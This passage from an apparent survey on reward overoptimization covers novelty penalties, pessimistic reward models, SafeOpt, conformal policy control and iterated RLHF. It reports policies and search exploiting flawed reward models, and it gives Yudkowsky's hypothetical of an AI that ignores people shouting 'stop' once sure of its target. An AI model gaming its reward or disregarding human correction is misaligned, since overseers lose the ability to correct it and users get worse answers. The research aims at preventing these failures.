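Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, generated the answers, and an OpenAssistant reward model scored them. The predictor learned from answers to training questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Yu and colleagues then tested the method on new GSM8K problems, on harder mathematics problems from MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Each cell of the table gives the highest percentage of correct answers at any N up to 512, then the percentage at N = 512.

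| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model and novelty | Novelty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points and accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points, so it is most useful to a designer who does not know when to stop searching. In a separate sweep of the weights, accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 76.0% at w = 0.4 and 81.0% at w = 0.8, then fell to 79.8% when novelty was the only criterion.

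In one problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The solution was wrong about whose laundry was half of whose, and it lacked the final line the instructions required. In another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct solution in the required format from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty score helps partly by filtering out badly formatted answers, which apparently count as wrong even if they contain the right number.

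The choice of features matters. When the predictor learned to imitate a network with random parameters instead of the reward model, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, and no weight improved on the reward model's peak. Yu and colleagues conclude that novelty must be measured in features relevant to the task.

A predictor with lower training error can be worse at detecting unusual answers. Predictors with the same architecture as the reward model had about half the prediction error of simpler ones, but led to accuracies of 78.4% and 80.2% at N = 512, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simpler ones. This is probably because the larger predictors also learned to reproduce the features of unusual answers.

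### When novelty alone works better

The penalty helped on both MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, even though the predictor had seen no questions from either. However, novelty alone did better than novelty combined with the reward model. On BigBench-Hard at N = 512, adding the reward model's ranking halved accuracy, from 22.1% to 11.0%.

A score of 1.7% is worse than guessing, since many BigBench-Hard tasks offer only a few possible answers. This suggests that the reward model was selecting answers that the automatic check could not read. Much of the improvement from 1.7% to 22.1% may therefore come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The novelty score is a second proxy that measures how closely an answer resembles the language model's usual solutions to school mathematics problems. It happened to be a better proxy than the reward model on these two benchmarks.

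The penalty does not automatically reduce the reward model's influence on unfamiliar questions, because best-of-N compares answers to the same question. Suppose two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, and the question is so unusual that each incurs a penalty of 5. The adjusted scores are −3 and −4, so the reward still determines which answer is selected. To optimize less on unfamiliar questions, a designer would have to compare novelty across questions, then lower N or raise w where novelty is high.

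### If all errors lie in unfamiliar directions

Yu and colleagues also prove that a novelty penalty works in a simplified setting. They represent each answer as a list of normally distributed features, some familiar and some unfamiliar. The true value depends only on the familiar features. The proxy scores these correctly but also gives credit for the unfamiliar ones.

In the simplest case, the true value is s and the proxy score is s + e, where s and e are independent standard normal variables and e comes from an unfamiliar feature. Among 512 answers, the highest true value averages 3.04, but the answer with the highest proxy score has an average true value of only 2.15. Subtracting |e| as a novelty penalty makes the score s if e is positive and s − 2|e| if e is negative, so no answer gains from its error. The answer with the highest adjusted score then has an average true value of about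 2.9.

As N increases, the shortfall from the best available answer grows without limit under the plain proxy but stays below a fixed bound with the penalty. This holds only if the true value does not depend on the unfamiliar feature e. If e contributes to the true value as it does to the proxy, plain best-of-512 averages 4.3 and the penalized version only about 3.6.

### Limiting the whole distribution

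Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit how far the distribution of selected answers may move from the reference policy, without measuring the novelty of any single answer. Instead of KL divergence, they use the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared difference between π(a)/π₀(a) and 1 under the reference policy. The policy that maximizes the average score minus β times this divergence is

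π(a) = π₀(a) × max(0, (U(a) − c)/β),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. The probability of an answer therefore grows in proportion to its score above a cut-off, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially with the score. The table shows the result for four answers that are equally likely under the reference policy.

| β | Score 1.0 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.1 |
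|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, draws N answers and estimates c from their scores. It then accepts answers at random, with probabilities proportional to the multipliers in the formula, and returns the first one accepted. A larger N brings the output closer to the intended distribution but does not change that distribution. In best-of-N, by contrast, a larger N increases both computation and optimization pressure.

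The method assumes that the reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy is at most ε. Let C be the average of (π/π₀)² under the reference policy. Then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

mean |X| under π = mean of (π/π₀)|X| under π₀ ≤ √C × ε.

For a quantilizer, C is 1/q, so the average error is at most ε/√q. With ε = 0.02 and q = 0.01, this limit is 0.2, compared with 2 if only the mean absolute error is known to be 0.02. The lower limit requires a stronger assumption, because squaring gives rare large errors more weight. In the earlier example of a proxy that overrates one option in 1,000 by 20, the mean absolute error is 0.02 but the root-mean-square error is 0.63.

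Huang and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss from best-of-N can grow in proportion to √N × ε. Even with the best N, the loss can be as large as roughly ε^(2/3), while the chi-squared method with the right β keeps it to roughly ε. If ε is 0.001, these losses are about 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. The right β depends on ε and on how well the reference policy covers good answers, which a designer may not know.

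The experiments show a smaller difference. With Phi-3-Mini as the language model and an OpenAssistant reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% compared with unselected answers. The chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%, about the size of the reported uncertainty. Across three benchmarks and four reward models, the method had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many differences were not statistically significant, and Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case. They suspect that best-of-N did well because every answer was either right or wrong, a case in which their theory also predicts good results for it. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) re-examines the case against best-of-N under different assumptions.

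The chi-squared method limits how far the whole distribution moves from the reference policy, while a novelty penalty applies to each answer. If a rambling wrong answer and a conventional correct one have the same score, the chi-squared method multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, but a novelty penalty can favor the conventional one. Yu and colleagues consider the chi-squared method too conservative because it restrains departures from the reference policy whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

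A novelty penalty, by contrast, does not limit how often the policy selects an answer that looks familiar. Suppose the reference policy gives a probability of one in 10,000 to an overrated answer with a score of 1.1 and no novelty. Best-of-100,000 will almost certainly select it. With this answer added to the four in the table, the chi-squared method with β = 0.2 selects it only about three times in 10,000, however many answers it draws.

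The same difference matters for habits that are harmless in moderation. In the ensemble experiments described earlier, lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data but about half of the trained policy's answers. A novelty penalty would probably have missed this change, because each list would have looked familiar on its own. But a policy that could not make any answer more than three times as likely could not have raised the share above 24%.

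Yu and colleagues combined the two methods on GSM8K and found that adding the chi-squared limit to their penalty gave about the same stability as the penalty alone.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

A novelty penalty applies to every unusual answer, including those that the reward model already scores low. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* instead lowers the scores of the answers that a search actually finds. Its method, PET, fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to minimize

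(mean score of best-of-n answers − mean score of reference answers) + β × loss on human comparisons.

At each step, the procedure selects the highest-scoring of n answers under the current reward model, then adjusts the model to lower that answer's score relative to the reference answers. The last term keeps the model consistent with the human comparisons. Subtracting the reference score matters because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

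Suppose people have compared short and medium-length summaries but never very long ones. Their comparisons don't determine how a very long summary should score, and an ordinary reward model might extrapolate and rate it highly. The search then finds the long summary, and fine-tuning lowers its score until another summary scores higher or the model starts to fit the comparisons less well. If people favoured a bad feature in the comparisons, the last term, which keeps the model consistent with those comparisons, preserves the error.

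The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger language model to compare their summaries with human ones. In best-of-64 sampling, summaries selected by the pessimistic reward model won 39.2% of comparisons, while those selected by the ordinary one won 32.0%. The next table gives the results for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from reference (nats) |
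|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |

Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic model prevented the collapse that occurred with the ordinary model. However, it beat the usual combination of an ordinary model and a KL penalty by only 0.6 points. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic model lowered the win rate by 4.8 points, which made using both precautions worse than using either one alone. This was probably because the penalty kept the policy away from good summaries that were unusual under the reference policy.

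The policy without a KL penalty also moved much further than the search used in fine-tuning. Best-of-64 diverges by at most about 3.2 nats from the policy it samples, while the final policy was 114 nats from the reference. The lower scores must have generalized well beyond the answers that the search found, at least on this task.

In a second task, writing positive film reviews, the researchers could compute the true target. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary training with a KL penalty and 95.0 for the best of the other methods. This result is better evidence because a judge's errors can't affect it, but positive sentiment is a simple target.

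The supporting theorem compares the result with any best-of-n policy that the preference data cover, and it assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. The theorem does not apply to a good policy that the data do not cover, so fine-tuning may lower the scores of that policy's answers too.

### Discounting rewards by their uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by a factor that grows with disagreement both within an ensemble of value estimates and among annotators. The key assumption, stated explicitly, is that the expected size of the proxy's error is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. The method relies on disagreement rather than novelty, so like other ensemble methods, it can fail when every member makes the same mistake.

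The evidence for it is weak. On a grid with deceptive reward tiles, the method reduced visits to them by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274, but average reward also fell, from about 166 to 1.23. Some of that loss is harmless because the deceptive tiles' rewards were false. But reaching the real goal gave a reward of 10, so the agent seems to have rarely reached it. An agent that never moved would also have avoided every deceptive tile. The annotators were simulated, and another table in the paper lists 10 visits rather than 274 for the same method on a grid of the same size.

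Division also raises negative values when it should lower them. If an uncertain action has an estimated value of −10 and the factor is 5, its discounted value is −2, which ranks above a guaranteed loss of 3. Subtracting a penalty would have lowered the action's value.

### Familiar mistakes and unfamiliar successes

Novelty is a useful sign of error only to the extent that the two occur together. Yu and colleagues trained their predictor on the language model's ordinary answers, as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. No one had checked the reward model's scores on those answers. The novelty score therefore measures distance from what the language model usually writes, which may differ from the answers on which the reward model is known to be accurate.

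The first kind of failure is an answer that looks familiar but is wrong. Language models often make conventional mistakes, such as a neat solution with one wrong number, and a novelty penalty is unlikely to reject them. On GSM8K, about 19% of the selected answers were still wrong at N = 512 with the penalty, though this is not an exact measure of the failure because some of those problems may have had no correct answer among the 512. MATH-500 provides clearer evidence. When novelty was the only criterion, accuracy fell from a peak of 13.6% to 11.9% at N = 512, so searching harder for familiar-looking answers eventually selected more wrong ones. This drop of 1.7 points is larger than the reported margin of error on either figure and fits the pattern expected when a second proxy is optimized too hard.

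The second kind of failure is penalizing an excellent answer because it is unfamiliar. The benchmark results for caution provide little evidence about this, because a conventional solution to a mathematics problem is usually as good as an original one. The summarization experiment provides more, since the best policy there was 114 nats from the reference and a KL penalty made it worse. A stronger penalty would reduce the first kind of failure only where mistakes look unusual, and it would make the second kind more common. Someone looking for a new proof or a new drug could lose the answers they wanted, because brilliant ideas and strange mistakes both get high novelty scores.

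## Refining the target step by step with a safety margin

A novelty penalty discourages an unfamiliar option indefinitely, but a designer can learn whether the option is any good by trying it. To do this safely, the designer optimizes a little inside the validated region, collects judgements on the new behaviour, corrects the proxy, widens the region to include the options that the judgements support, and repeats the process.

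A safety margin limits how far each round may go. If the proxy predicts a value of 7 for an option and could be wrong by up to 1.5, the designer treats the option as worth 5.5 and tries it only if 5.5 is acceptable. The designer may shrink the margin when new judgements show that the proxy's errors are smaller than the margin allowed for, but not just because the proxy score has risen.

### A proxy that leaves something out

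A proxy that works well at first may need replacing later. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows this in a model where people value several attributes of the world and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot maximizes a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. In one example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

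Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, which uses up all the resources. The table shows what happens as the system raises revenue and engagement together.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

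At first, a small loss of diversity and well-being brings a large gain in revenue and engagement. Beyond 5, further losses outweigh further gains, but the proxy keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. They also prove that the true value eventually falls below any chosen level, provided that large enough changes in every direction are either impossible or undesirable, and that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

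One remedy is to stop the robot from affecting the omitted attributes, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in true value. In this example, however, that leaves nothing to gain, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units. A large set of attributes that nobody has listed is also hard to hold constant.

The other remedy is to update the proxy often enough. The designer includes the attributes for which extra resources currently add the most value, and revises the list before that changes. Revenue and engagement are the right choice until all four attributes reach 5, at which point the designer should stop the system. This works if the robot sacrifices omitted attributes only as much as it must to improve the proxy. A robot that might ruin one attribute for a trivial gain in another could do so before the first update, so the only safe course would be to switch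 it off immediately. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere when they update the proxy.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. In each round, the proxy covers only the attribute that would benefit most from extra resources and the one that would benefit least, and the robot leaves the others alone. In this example, the first round trades diversity for revenue until both are 5, and the second trades well-being for engagement until both are 5. The true value rises from 16 to 18 and then to 20, and neither round overshoots.

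### SafeOpt

The model assumes that people can see the whole state and know which attributes matter most in it. The SafeOpt algorithm, from *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), works with noisy measurements of V instead. It tries an option only if the measurements so far show, with high confidence, that the option's value is above a threshold h.

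The designer supplies at least one option that is known to be safe. From the measurements, a statistical model called a Gaussian process calculates an estimate of V and a standard deviation for every option. The confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. SafeOpt also assumes that V is smooth in the sense of Lipschitz continuity, which means that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between options. A new option x′ counts as safe if some safe option x satisfies

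lower bound at x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ h.

Suppose a cook wants to find the best amount of chilli for a dish without ever serving a version that guests would rate below 5 out of 10 on average. The cook knows that 2 grams is safe and that one gram more or less changes the average rating by at most 1 point. After a few servings with 2 grams, the estimated average rating is 7, with an interval from 6 to 8. The lower bound is 1 point above the threshold, so any amount from 1 to 3 grams is safe. Further servings narrow the interval to between 6.8 and 7.2, so the safe range grows to between 0.2 and 3.8 grams. The cook can now try 3.8 grams. If the lower bound there is 7.3, the safe range extends to 6.1 grams.

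More servings of the same dish therefore shrink the margin by reducing the allowance for noise, and a serving closer to the new amount shrinks it by reducing the allowance for distance. Both reductions are valid only if the ratings are right on average. If guests politely give an 8 to a dish they dislike, the interval narrows around the wrong value and the range widens based on false evidence.

In each round, SafeOpt identifies the safe options that might be the best or might extend the safe range, and measures the one with the widest interval. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, every option it measures meets the threshold, and after enough rounds it finds an option nearly as good as the best one it can reach safely. It may miss better options elsewhere. If ratings fall below 5 between 7 and 8 grams, the cook will never discover an excellent dish with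 10 grams.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded film ratings and muscle responses to electrical stimulation in rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt very rarely recommended a film below the threshold, while a standard algorithm without the safety rule soon recommended one. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, SafeOpt's next four recommendations were all above the threshold, but the standard algorithm's fourth was below it.

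### How wide the margin should be

SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if L and the interval widths are right. If a gram of chilli can really change the rating by 2 points, the dish with 3.8 grams might score only 3.4. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes L as critical to safety and typically unknown. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out that estimating L from data is circular, because the measurements needed for the estimate must already be safe.

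Some versions of SafeOpt don't use L, so their safety depends entirely on the confidence intervals. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which tunes the controllers of small flying robots, counts an option as safe if its own lower confidence bound is above the threshold. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) recommends the same rule when L is hard to estimate.

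The intervals that Sui and colleagues' theorem calls for can be extremely wide. The theorem multiplies the standard deviation by

√(2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ)),

where B limits how complex V may be, γ measures how much t measurements can reveal about it, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With B and γ both equal to 1, ten measurements and δ = 5%, the multiplier is about 211. If the cook's standard deviation is 0.1 points, the interval would extend 21 points in each direction on a ten-point scale, and the cook could never try anything new.

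Fiedler and colleagues report that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants has used a rule of thumb instead, such as a multiplier of 2, 3 or 4. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one test function with a multiplier of 2, and it measured at least one unsafe option in 2,862 runs. L was correct, with 10% to spare, so the failures came from intervals that were too narrow. In another test, they used 100 functions and took measurements from only a quarter of the range. The true function left the interval in 27% of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between functions. The rule of thumb must therefore have worked nearly always for some functions and hardly ever for others.

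Newer formulas give much narrower intervals that are still valid, but they also require a limit on the complexity of V, which is very hard to derive from practical knowledge. Fiedler and colleagues' algorithm, LoSBO, doesn't need this limit for safety and relies on L instead. L describes how fast the outcome can change, which an engineer may at least be able to judge.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a more recent method for robots, still says that a large enough fixed multiplier keeps exploration safe in practice. This may be true for a particular robot, but a designer can't find the right multiplier by trial and error if a single error is unacceptable.

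### Calibrating on a safe policy's record

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids assumptions about the shape of V by using records of how a trusted policy has performed. The method starts with a safe policy, whose average loss is within the user's tolerance, and a new policy that has been optimized but not tested. It limits the new policy's probability for each action to at most c times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The method uses the records to choose c, where a small c reproduces the safe policy and a large c gives the new one.

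Suppose a chatbot gives three kinds of answers to medical questions, and the user will accept false answers 10% of the time.

| Kind of answer | Safe policy | New policy | False in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 20% | 2% |
| Detailed | 9% | 50% | 10% |
| Speculative | 1% | 30% | 60% |

The safe policy gives false answers 3.3% of the time, and the new policy would give them 23.4% of the time. With c = 2, the new policy's probabilities become 20%, 18% and 2%, which are rescaled to 50%, 45% and 5%. Detailed answers are then five times as common as in the records, so each record of a detailed answer counts five times. The estimated false rate from the reweighted records is 8.5%.

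To allow for the limited number of records, the method adds one imaginary record of a false answer, with the largest weight any record could have. With 1,000 records, the weights add up to 1,000, those of the false answers add up to 85, and the largest possible weight is 5. The cautious estimate is therefore (85 + 5)/(1,000 + 5), or 9.0%. The next table gives this estimate for other caps and numbers of records, assuming the proportions stay the same.

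| c | No margin | 100 records | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 12.9% | 9.0% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 14.9% | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 11.9% | 11.3% |

The procedure starts at the smallest cap and stops before the first one that exceeds 10%. Among these caps, it selects 1 when there are 100 records, 2 when there are 1,000 and 3 when there are 10,000.

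If every answer can become up to five times as likely, a quantilizer's bound allows a false rate of 16.5%, five times the safe policy's. The records justify the lower figure of 9.0% because they show that detailed answers, which account for most of the change, are usually true.

A designer might instead estimate the risk of every cap and choose the largest one that looks acceptable. This would repeat the optimizer's curse, since an aggressive policy may look safe only because its estimate is too low. Searching upwards from the safe policy makes this less likely, because every smaller cap has to pass too. The remaining bias appears in Prinster and colleagues' guarantee:

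average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here α is the tolerance, B is the largest possible loss, and ε is the proportional change in the chosen cap when one record replaces another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the average loss is at most 0.118.

### When the agent chooses its own data

After the first round, some records come from policies the agent chose in response to earlier records. Ordinary calibration fails here because it assumes that past and future cases are interchangeable. Prinster and colleagues can correct for the difference because each policy's probability of taking each action is known. The correction assumes that the same action in the same context still leads to the same results.

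The agent's choices also make the records more useful. If the chatbot gives 1,000 answers with c = 2, about 50 will be speculative, compared with ten of the safe policy's 1,000. The next calibration will then have much more evidence about the answers that limit the cap.

SafeOpt instead handles self-chosen data by using confidence intervals that must hold for every option and every round at once, so they remain valid whichever option the algorithm measures next. This requirement is partly why the theorem's multiplier is so large, since an ordinary 95% interval has to hold for only one option at one time.

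Computing the exact weights in conformal policy control is infeasible because they depend on every order in which the records could have arrived. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. The theorem covers only exact weights, so the practical implementation, like SafeOpt's, lacks the full guarantee.

The experiments suggest that the approximation works reasonably well. On three datasets, a learner chose which examples to have labelled, and some choices broke an artificial constraint. The method kept violations at the target of 20% while the learner's prediction error fell, in some cases below that of a learner with no limit on violations. In another test, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated problem that resembles the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals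 eventually violated the constraints. With tolerances above 60%, the method gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer tests. Such a loose tolerance makes sense only because a failed proposal in a simulation is harmless.

Prinster and colleagues also used a related procedure to filter claims out of a chatbot's medical answers. The share of remaining claims that were false stayed within the target at every level they tested, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives did.

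All of these guarantees are averages over contexts. If one question in ten concerns a rare illness, a chatbot with a false rate of 5% might be wrong 1% of the time about common illnesses and 41% of the time about rare ones. If questions about rare illnesses then become more common, its overall false rate rises and the designer has to calibrate again.

### Several rounds of human feedback

Developers of language models often run this loop without an explicit safety margin. They collect human preferences between the latest model's answers, train a new reward model on those preferences, optimize the policy again and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four such rounds, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement, as Coste and colleagues did in their ensemble experiments.

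In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large model picked the better one. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter proxy on these choices, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the proxy. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.0001, so it hardly restrained the policy. The researchers compared several ways of carrying data, reward models and policies over from one round to the next, usually with eight random seeds each.

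In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the base model still had a positive true score at that distance. The gap between the proxy score and the true score narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. The average scores also didn't reflect all of the error, because in every round the distributions of proxy and true scores diverged again once the policy had moved far enough.

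Training the proxy on the preferences from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This proxy had four times as much data by the end, which probably explains part of its advantage. But a proxy trained only on the latest preferences also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, with the same amount of data, so judgements on the policy's current behaviour help even without more data. Averaging the reward models from all rounds was not clearly better than using the latest one at this size, though ensembles improved considerably when the proxies had 160 million parameters.

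Restarting each round from the base model was the most robust choice of starting policy. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a point between the previous starting point and the latest policy led to steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

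A restart discards the policy's bad habits but keeps the judgements on them, so the new proxy can penalize those habits from the beginning. But each new policy has to relearn whatever was good about the last one, which limits how far the process can go. Starting from the latest policy would make more sense if each round stopped before overoptimization set in. Wolf and colleagues stress the importance of early stopping in that case, but a designer needs a trustworthy measure of V to know when to stop. Their simulated judge was as reliable on strange answers as on ordinary ones, but human judges may not be.

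### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Restarting worked in this simulation because a bad policy did no lasting damage. Discarding a real model doesn't undo the effects of what it has already done. Refining the target from feedback works only if errors vary smoothly enough for the margin to cover them, or if developers discover them before they do serious harm.

SafeOpt relies on smoothness, which is plausible for amounts of chilli or the settings of a controller but much less so for a computer agent's actions. An instruction to delete last year's temporary files differs by one word from one to delete last year's files. If distance is measured in words, no reasonable L bounds the difference in value, so a designer would need a measure of distance that reflects the consequences.

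Sui and colleagues also assume that a decision doesn't affect the situation in which the agent makes the next one. They contrast this with research that requires an agent to be able to recover from every state it visits. Recoverability is a more general form of safety, but a policy that satisfies it doesn't always exist, and the algorithms are more complex and aren't guaranteed to find a good solution.

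It also matters whether a guarantee limits the chance of failure over the whole search, as SafeOpt's does, or the average loss each time the agent acts, as conformal policy control's does. If each of 100 independent actions has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. To keep the total below 1%, the chance per action can be at most about one in 10,000. Certifying such a low rate takes many calibration records. Even if none of them shows a failure, the imaginary failure alone means the safe policy needs about 10,000 records, and a policy that makes some actions five times as likely needs about 50,000.

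Delayed harm causes a similar problem. If the loop runs every week and a harmful change takes a month to show, the designer will have widened the region about four times before the first bad result arrives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is that the robot must not outpace human reaction, so the reaction time has to include the time the damage takes to appear.

How much this matters depends on the application. Fiedler and colleagues note that a crash may destroy one robot but be only a failed trial for another. In the second case, a designer can accept a few crashes in exchange for bolder exploration and a better final policy. Designers can also make some actions reversible, for example by copying a database before an agent edits it. When they can't, the agent has to decide without feedback on the action itself, or leave the decision to a mentor.

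## When the confidence estimate is itself wrong

Every method described so far depends on an estimate of where the proxy is reliable, such as an error bound, a spread of scores or a distance from familiar behaviour. In Arbital's article on Goodhart's curse, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues from three premises that a wide enough search will find the places where such an estimate is wrong.

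1. A hard search for high values of any quantity tends to find options that the quantity overrates.
2. A cautious score, such as the proxy score minus an uncertainty penalty, is a quantity of this kind.
3. The penalty is too small for some of the options that the search can reach.

The search therefore tends to choose options that are less reliable than they look. A designer could add another penalty for errors in the uncertainty estimate, but the same argument would apply to the new score and to every later correction.

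Suppose 1% of options have an error that the penalty misses. The cautious scores of the other options follow a standard normal distribution, and a missed error raises an option's score by 5 or 1.

| Options searched | Chance of meeting a missed error | Chance of choosing it, if it adds 5 | Chance of choosing it, if it adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 8% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 15% |

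When the search comes across a candidate with a missed error, it almost always chooses that candidate if the error is large compared with the ordinary differences between scores. If the error is small, the search usually chooses something else, and the loss is modest when it doesn't.

An imperfect penalty is still worth having. If 20% of options carry large errors and the penalty catches 19 out of 20 of them, 1% of options still carry an uncaught error. A search over ten options then has a 10% chance of including one, compared with 89% without the penalty. The designer can search about 22 times as many options at the same risk, but a search over thousands will fail either way.

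### Uncertainty about the wrong target

An agent can also accurately estimate its uncertainty about the wrong target. Yudkowsky distinguishes the true target V from T, the formal target that designers give the agent in the hope that it matches V. For example, T might define human values by some procedure applied to human brains. The agent's uncertainty is about T, so it protects against errors in T only where T differs from V and also happens to be hard to estimate.

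In Yudkowsky's example, a young AI knows little about brains, so it treats people's behaviour as evidence about T and listens when they object. Later it scans a brain in detail and correctly learns that, under its designers' definition of T, it should give people heroin. It is no longer uncertain about T, so it loses its reason to be careful, and people shouting "stop" no longer give it new evidence.

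Jeremy Gillen's design avoids this growing certainty. When a commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* worried that the agent would become sure it had found the human utility function, Gillen replied that the agent's distribution over utility functions stays fixed while it acts. But Yudkowsky's article points out that an agent that can't resolve its uncertainty doesn't learn from protests either. Designers who fix the distribution therefore need a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on changing its beliefs.

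### Erring on the safe side

The uncertainty estimate does not have to be accurate if it is never too low. Let e(a) be an estimated limit on how much the proxy overrates option a, and let S(a) = U(a) − e(a) be the cautious score. If the limit is correct for every option, then V(a) ≥ S(a). The option a with the highest cautious score therefore satisfies

V(a) ≥ S(a) ≥ S(b)

for every other option b. If some limits are too low, but never by more than δ, the chosen option is still worth at least S(b) − δ. A small mistake in the uncertainty estimate therefore causes only a small loss, however hard the agent searches, and the designer doesn't need an endless series of further penalties.

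Suppose one restaurant has a rating of 4.9 that could be up to 0.6 too high, and another has a rating of 4.5 that could be up to 0.1 too high. Subtracting these error limits gives cautious scores of 4.3 and 4.4, so a visitor chooses the second restaurant and can count on at least 4.4 stars. If either error limit could itself be too low by up to 0.2, the visitor can still count on at least 4.2.

As with the 2ε argument for proxies, δ has to hold for every option the search can reach. Doubling all the limits helps if they are all too low by the same factor, but not if one restaurant's limit is 0.1 and its real error is 2. Subtracting another 2 stars from every restaurant's score would cover that error but leave the ranking unchanged. The visitor would still choose the overrated restaurant unless the lower scores made them stay at home.

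### Is uncertainty easier to learn than value?

Gillen argues that an agent can learn where it is ignorant more easily than it can learn what people want. Human values are complex, but a useful rule for uncertainty can be simple, such as being less certain the further an outcome is from the training data. Someone who has never eaten Ethiopian food can easily tell that a dish is new to them, even though they can't predict whether they will like it.

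The rule is only as good as its measure of distance. In the best-of-N experiments, the novelty penalty worked much better with the reward model's features than with those of a random network. A designer who doesn't know which features matter to people may have to learn them, and a search can exploit the learned features too. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article compares Goodhart's curse to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a neural network give a chosen output. There are many ways to do this when the input has many dimensions. So if a neural network computes the distance from the training data, a search might find a strange option for which the network computes a small distance.

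Experiments give this reply limited support. Gleave and Irving found a weak relation between disagreement and error, but this is only indirect evidence against Gillen, because his rule uses distance. The novelty experiments test his idea more directly. In them, the penalty demoted many strange answers but could not reject mistakes that looked ordinary. Gillen's claim is therefore plausible for visibly unusual options. His rule doesn't help where the training data are wrong, because an option close to those data will look safe.

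Fischer, benjaminko, Gillen and colleagues (2023) note in *AISC team report* that extra caution is useful when an agent's beliefs about the true utility function are badly calibrated or depend heavily on the choice of prior. But if the agent derives its uncertainty estimate from those same beliefs, the estimate is least trustworthy in the cases where the agent most needs it.

### Limits that the search cannot influence

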